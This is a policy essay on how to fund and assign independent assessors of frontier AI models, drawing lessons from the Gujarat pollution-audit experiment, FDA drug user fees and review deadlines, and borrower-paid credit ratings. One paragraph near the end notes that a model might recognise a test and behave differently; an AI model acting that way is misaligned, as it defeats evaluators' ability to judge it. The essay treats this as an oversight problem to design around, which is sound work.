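Each change could fail without the others. If a central pool pays the auditors but factories still choose them, lenient auditors will get more work. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor assigned at random could skip the visit and keep the fee. With repeat checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because they would need factories to hire them again.

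The evidence on the separate parts of the new system is weaker because it comes from comparisons that the researchers did not randomise. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors working under the old system also became more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their clients. These results suggest that both checks and rewards mattered. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without monitoring.

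The Gujarat experiment is relevant to proposals to pay AI assessors from a levy. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, says there would be significant benefits if a regulator chose the auditors or paid them from a central fund. The experiment supports doing both and adding repeat checks, but it gives little support to changing the payment alone. *Outsider Oversight* also suggests that an oversight board could make companies change auditors regularly, but Gujarat's old system had such a rule and it didn't keep the auditors honest.

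A separate part of the project tested whether more government inspections would help. The researchers hired recently retired board staff and raised the average number of inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 per factory per year. The board then sent these factories more than twice as many notices of violations, but it didn't impose significantly more of its costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly. The analysis was preliminary, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement. Still, it suggests that government funding for more AI testing may achieve little if nobody has the power to act on the results.

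### How drug companies came to fund their regulator

A drug company cannot choose a more lenient inspector, because only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a new drug for sale in the United States. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, fees from drug companies have helped cover the cost of the agency's reviews. In the 2026 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data is $4,682,003, and all the fees together should raise about $1.43 billion, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing* (2025). Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace (*Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, 2026) that the money pays for more reviewers and faster reviews but does not buy approval.

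The industry has more influence over the terms of the whole programme. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates fees and performance goals with the companies it regulates (Holland & Knight, *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters*, 2026). The latest talks took more than a year (Mondaq, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026). Congress makes the final decision, but the FDA has a strong reason to reach a deal because it will lose much of the money that pays its reviewers if Congress lets the law lapse after September 2027.

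Fees made up $3.6 billion of the FDA's $6.8 billion budget request for 2026, or 53 per cent, up from about 49 per cent the year before. Those figures cover everything the agency does, including food safety, and the share for drugs alone is probably higher. In 2013, Citeline's *FDA's Budget Proposal* reported that fees had covered just over half of spending on human drugs in 2012 and would reach nearly two-thirds under the proposal for 2014. The Trump administration's proposals for 2027 would shift more of the agency's costs from taxpayers to industry, according to the National Law Review.

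By law, the fees are supposed to add to taxpayers' money, not replace it. The FDA can use them only if Congress provides a minimum amount and the agency spends enough of its own budget on reviews. Citeline's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported that FDA employees feared they would have to cut other work to meet the spending requirement. A similar rule for AI could protect assessments before release but take resources away from investigating incidents afterwards.

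### Faster reviews and the deadline study

In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. By 2008 its goal was to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Supporters of the fees claim a larger improvement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) compares an average of more than 29 months in 1992 with current medians of 12 months for standard reviews and eight for priority reviews. A few very slow reviews can raise an average without affecting the median, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gain. There was also no comparison group of drugs reviewed without fees. But more reviewers are a likely cause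 of such a large and lasting fall in review times, which benefited patients who needed the drugs.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that got more time. A reviewer with a few days left and an unanswered question might well approve the drug.

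The FDA replied that the study contained errors. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said the agency's records had errors too. In his revised figures, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem later, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He stood by his conclusion. But 15 per cent is only about 13 drugs, so correcting the records of a few could change the result noticeably.

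The study found that drugs that got extra time did better. If difficult drugs simply took longer to review and would have caused more problems anyway, the drugs that got extra time should have done at least as badly as the others. The finding is therefore a reasonable, though not conclusive, warning about deadlines.

The study is weaker evidence against fees. The law already applied to all the drugs approved in those years, so the study could not compare an industry-funded regulator with a taxpayer-funded one. Congress could impose a deadline on either kind of regulator. The fees matter because each renewal lets the industry bargain over how quickly its regulator works.

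The latest deal would loosen the deadlines slightly by letting the FDA extend a review once if an inspection of the drug's factory found problems that the company was addressing, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The Chamber complains that the agency turns down too many applications that it could eventually approve. A reviewer who runs out of time can reject an application as well as approve it, so deadlines may sometimes delay good drugs too.

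### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating, and regulators in many countries rely on the result. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar arrangement for AI assessors.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how the source of payment affects credit ratings. In one, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake. A difference in methods alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

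Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one rating agency that judged securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, so someone at the agency evidently knew enough to give a better rating. The size of the gap also predicted later downgrades. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both fit what the auditors did in Gujarat.

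After the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, borrowers still choose which credit rating agency to hire. New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment, and later legislation limited the other services they could sell to the companies they rate. Upfront payment makes it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee over a bad rating, but the agency still wants the borrower's next contract.

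### An agreed measure and a repeatable check

In Gujarat, it was clear what auditors of factory smoke should measure and what the limit was. AI evaluation is less settled. Two honest evaluators can get different scores from the same model and disagree about what score would be dangerous. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access for AI auditors, treats the question of what to test as settled so that it can concentrate on how to carry out an audit. Changing who pays evaluators would make it easier for them to report a bad result, but it wouldn't resolve their disagreements about what to measure and what counts as dangerous.

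Repeat checks would work best for automated tests. A second laboratory could run the same tasks on the same version of a model if the developer kept that version available. A large difference in scores would need an explanation. But a repeat check would not catch a badly designed test, because both laboratories would get the same misleading score. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore asks auditors to make sure that an evaluation measures what it claims to measure and that its results apply outside the test.

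Red teaming is much harder to repeat. A second team might find a different weakness, or none, even if the first team made no mistakes. If assessors' pay depended on how closely the two teams agreed, they would have a reason to stick to familiar attacks. It would be better to check that the reported attacks work and that the team spent the time it claimed, and perhaps to pay extra for serious new faults.

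Factories knew their audit dates in advance, so they could also prepare by running their filters on the day. An AI developer might similarly train a model on the kind of test questions it expects, or the model might recognise a test and behave differently. Unannounced tests of the version customers use would make this harder, but would come too late to influence the release.

### Few evaluators and few companies

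Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. Engineering colleges provided a separate group of qualified people to check the firms' work. Outside evaluators of frontier models are much scarcer, and many know one another, so the person checking a report could easily be a former colleague of the person who wrote it, or a competitor for the next assignment.

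Another problem is that there are few developers, so assessors would keep returning to the same ones. If a government randomly assigned five assessors to five developers each year, each assessor would return to a given company every five years on average. The company could not dismiss an assessor for a harsh report, but the assessor's staff might still hope for a job there. Assigning assessors separately for each new model would give the government more chances to vary the pairings and compare the results, but each new assessor would have to spend time learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

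The same change might also achieve less in AI because there may be less outright fraud to remove. The largest polluters in Gujarat had to use a different class of auditors, mostly big non-profit institutions, and the researchers expected their system to help less with them because these auditors had reputations to protect. METR and similar groups are more like those institutions than like the firms that sold reports for 10,000 rupees. But reputation isn't a complete safeguard, since the credit rating agencies had reputations to protect too.

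### Penalties, fees and permission to sell

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the state pollution board could close factories. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten factories in the sample. The European Commission comes closest to having such a power among the bodies that oversee AI developers, but has not yet used it.

The drug fees depend on the FDA's power to block sales of a new drug until it approves it, which means a company gains a lot by paying for a quicker decision. A frontier developer doesn't need approval before releasing a model in the United States, so it has no such reason to pay, and Congress would have to make the fee compulsory.

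If Congress also required approval before release, developers would probably ask for review deadlines in return for paying the levy, as drug companies did. They would want very short deadlines because they release new models so often. Congress could avoid some of the FDA's difficulty by making the levy permanent and setting the deadlines itself, with advice from the people who do the testing. The regulator could then keep its staff without negotiating a new agreement with the industry every five years.
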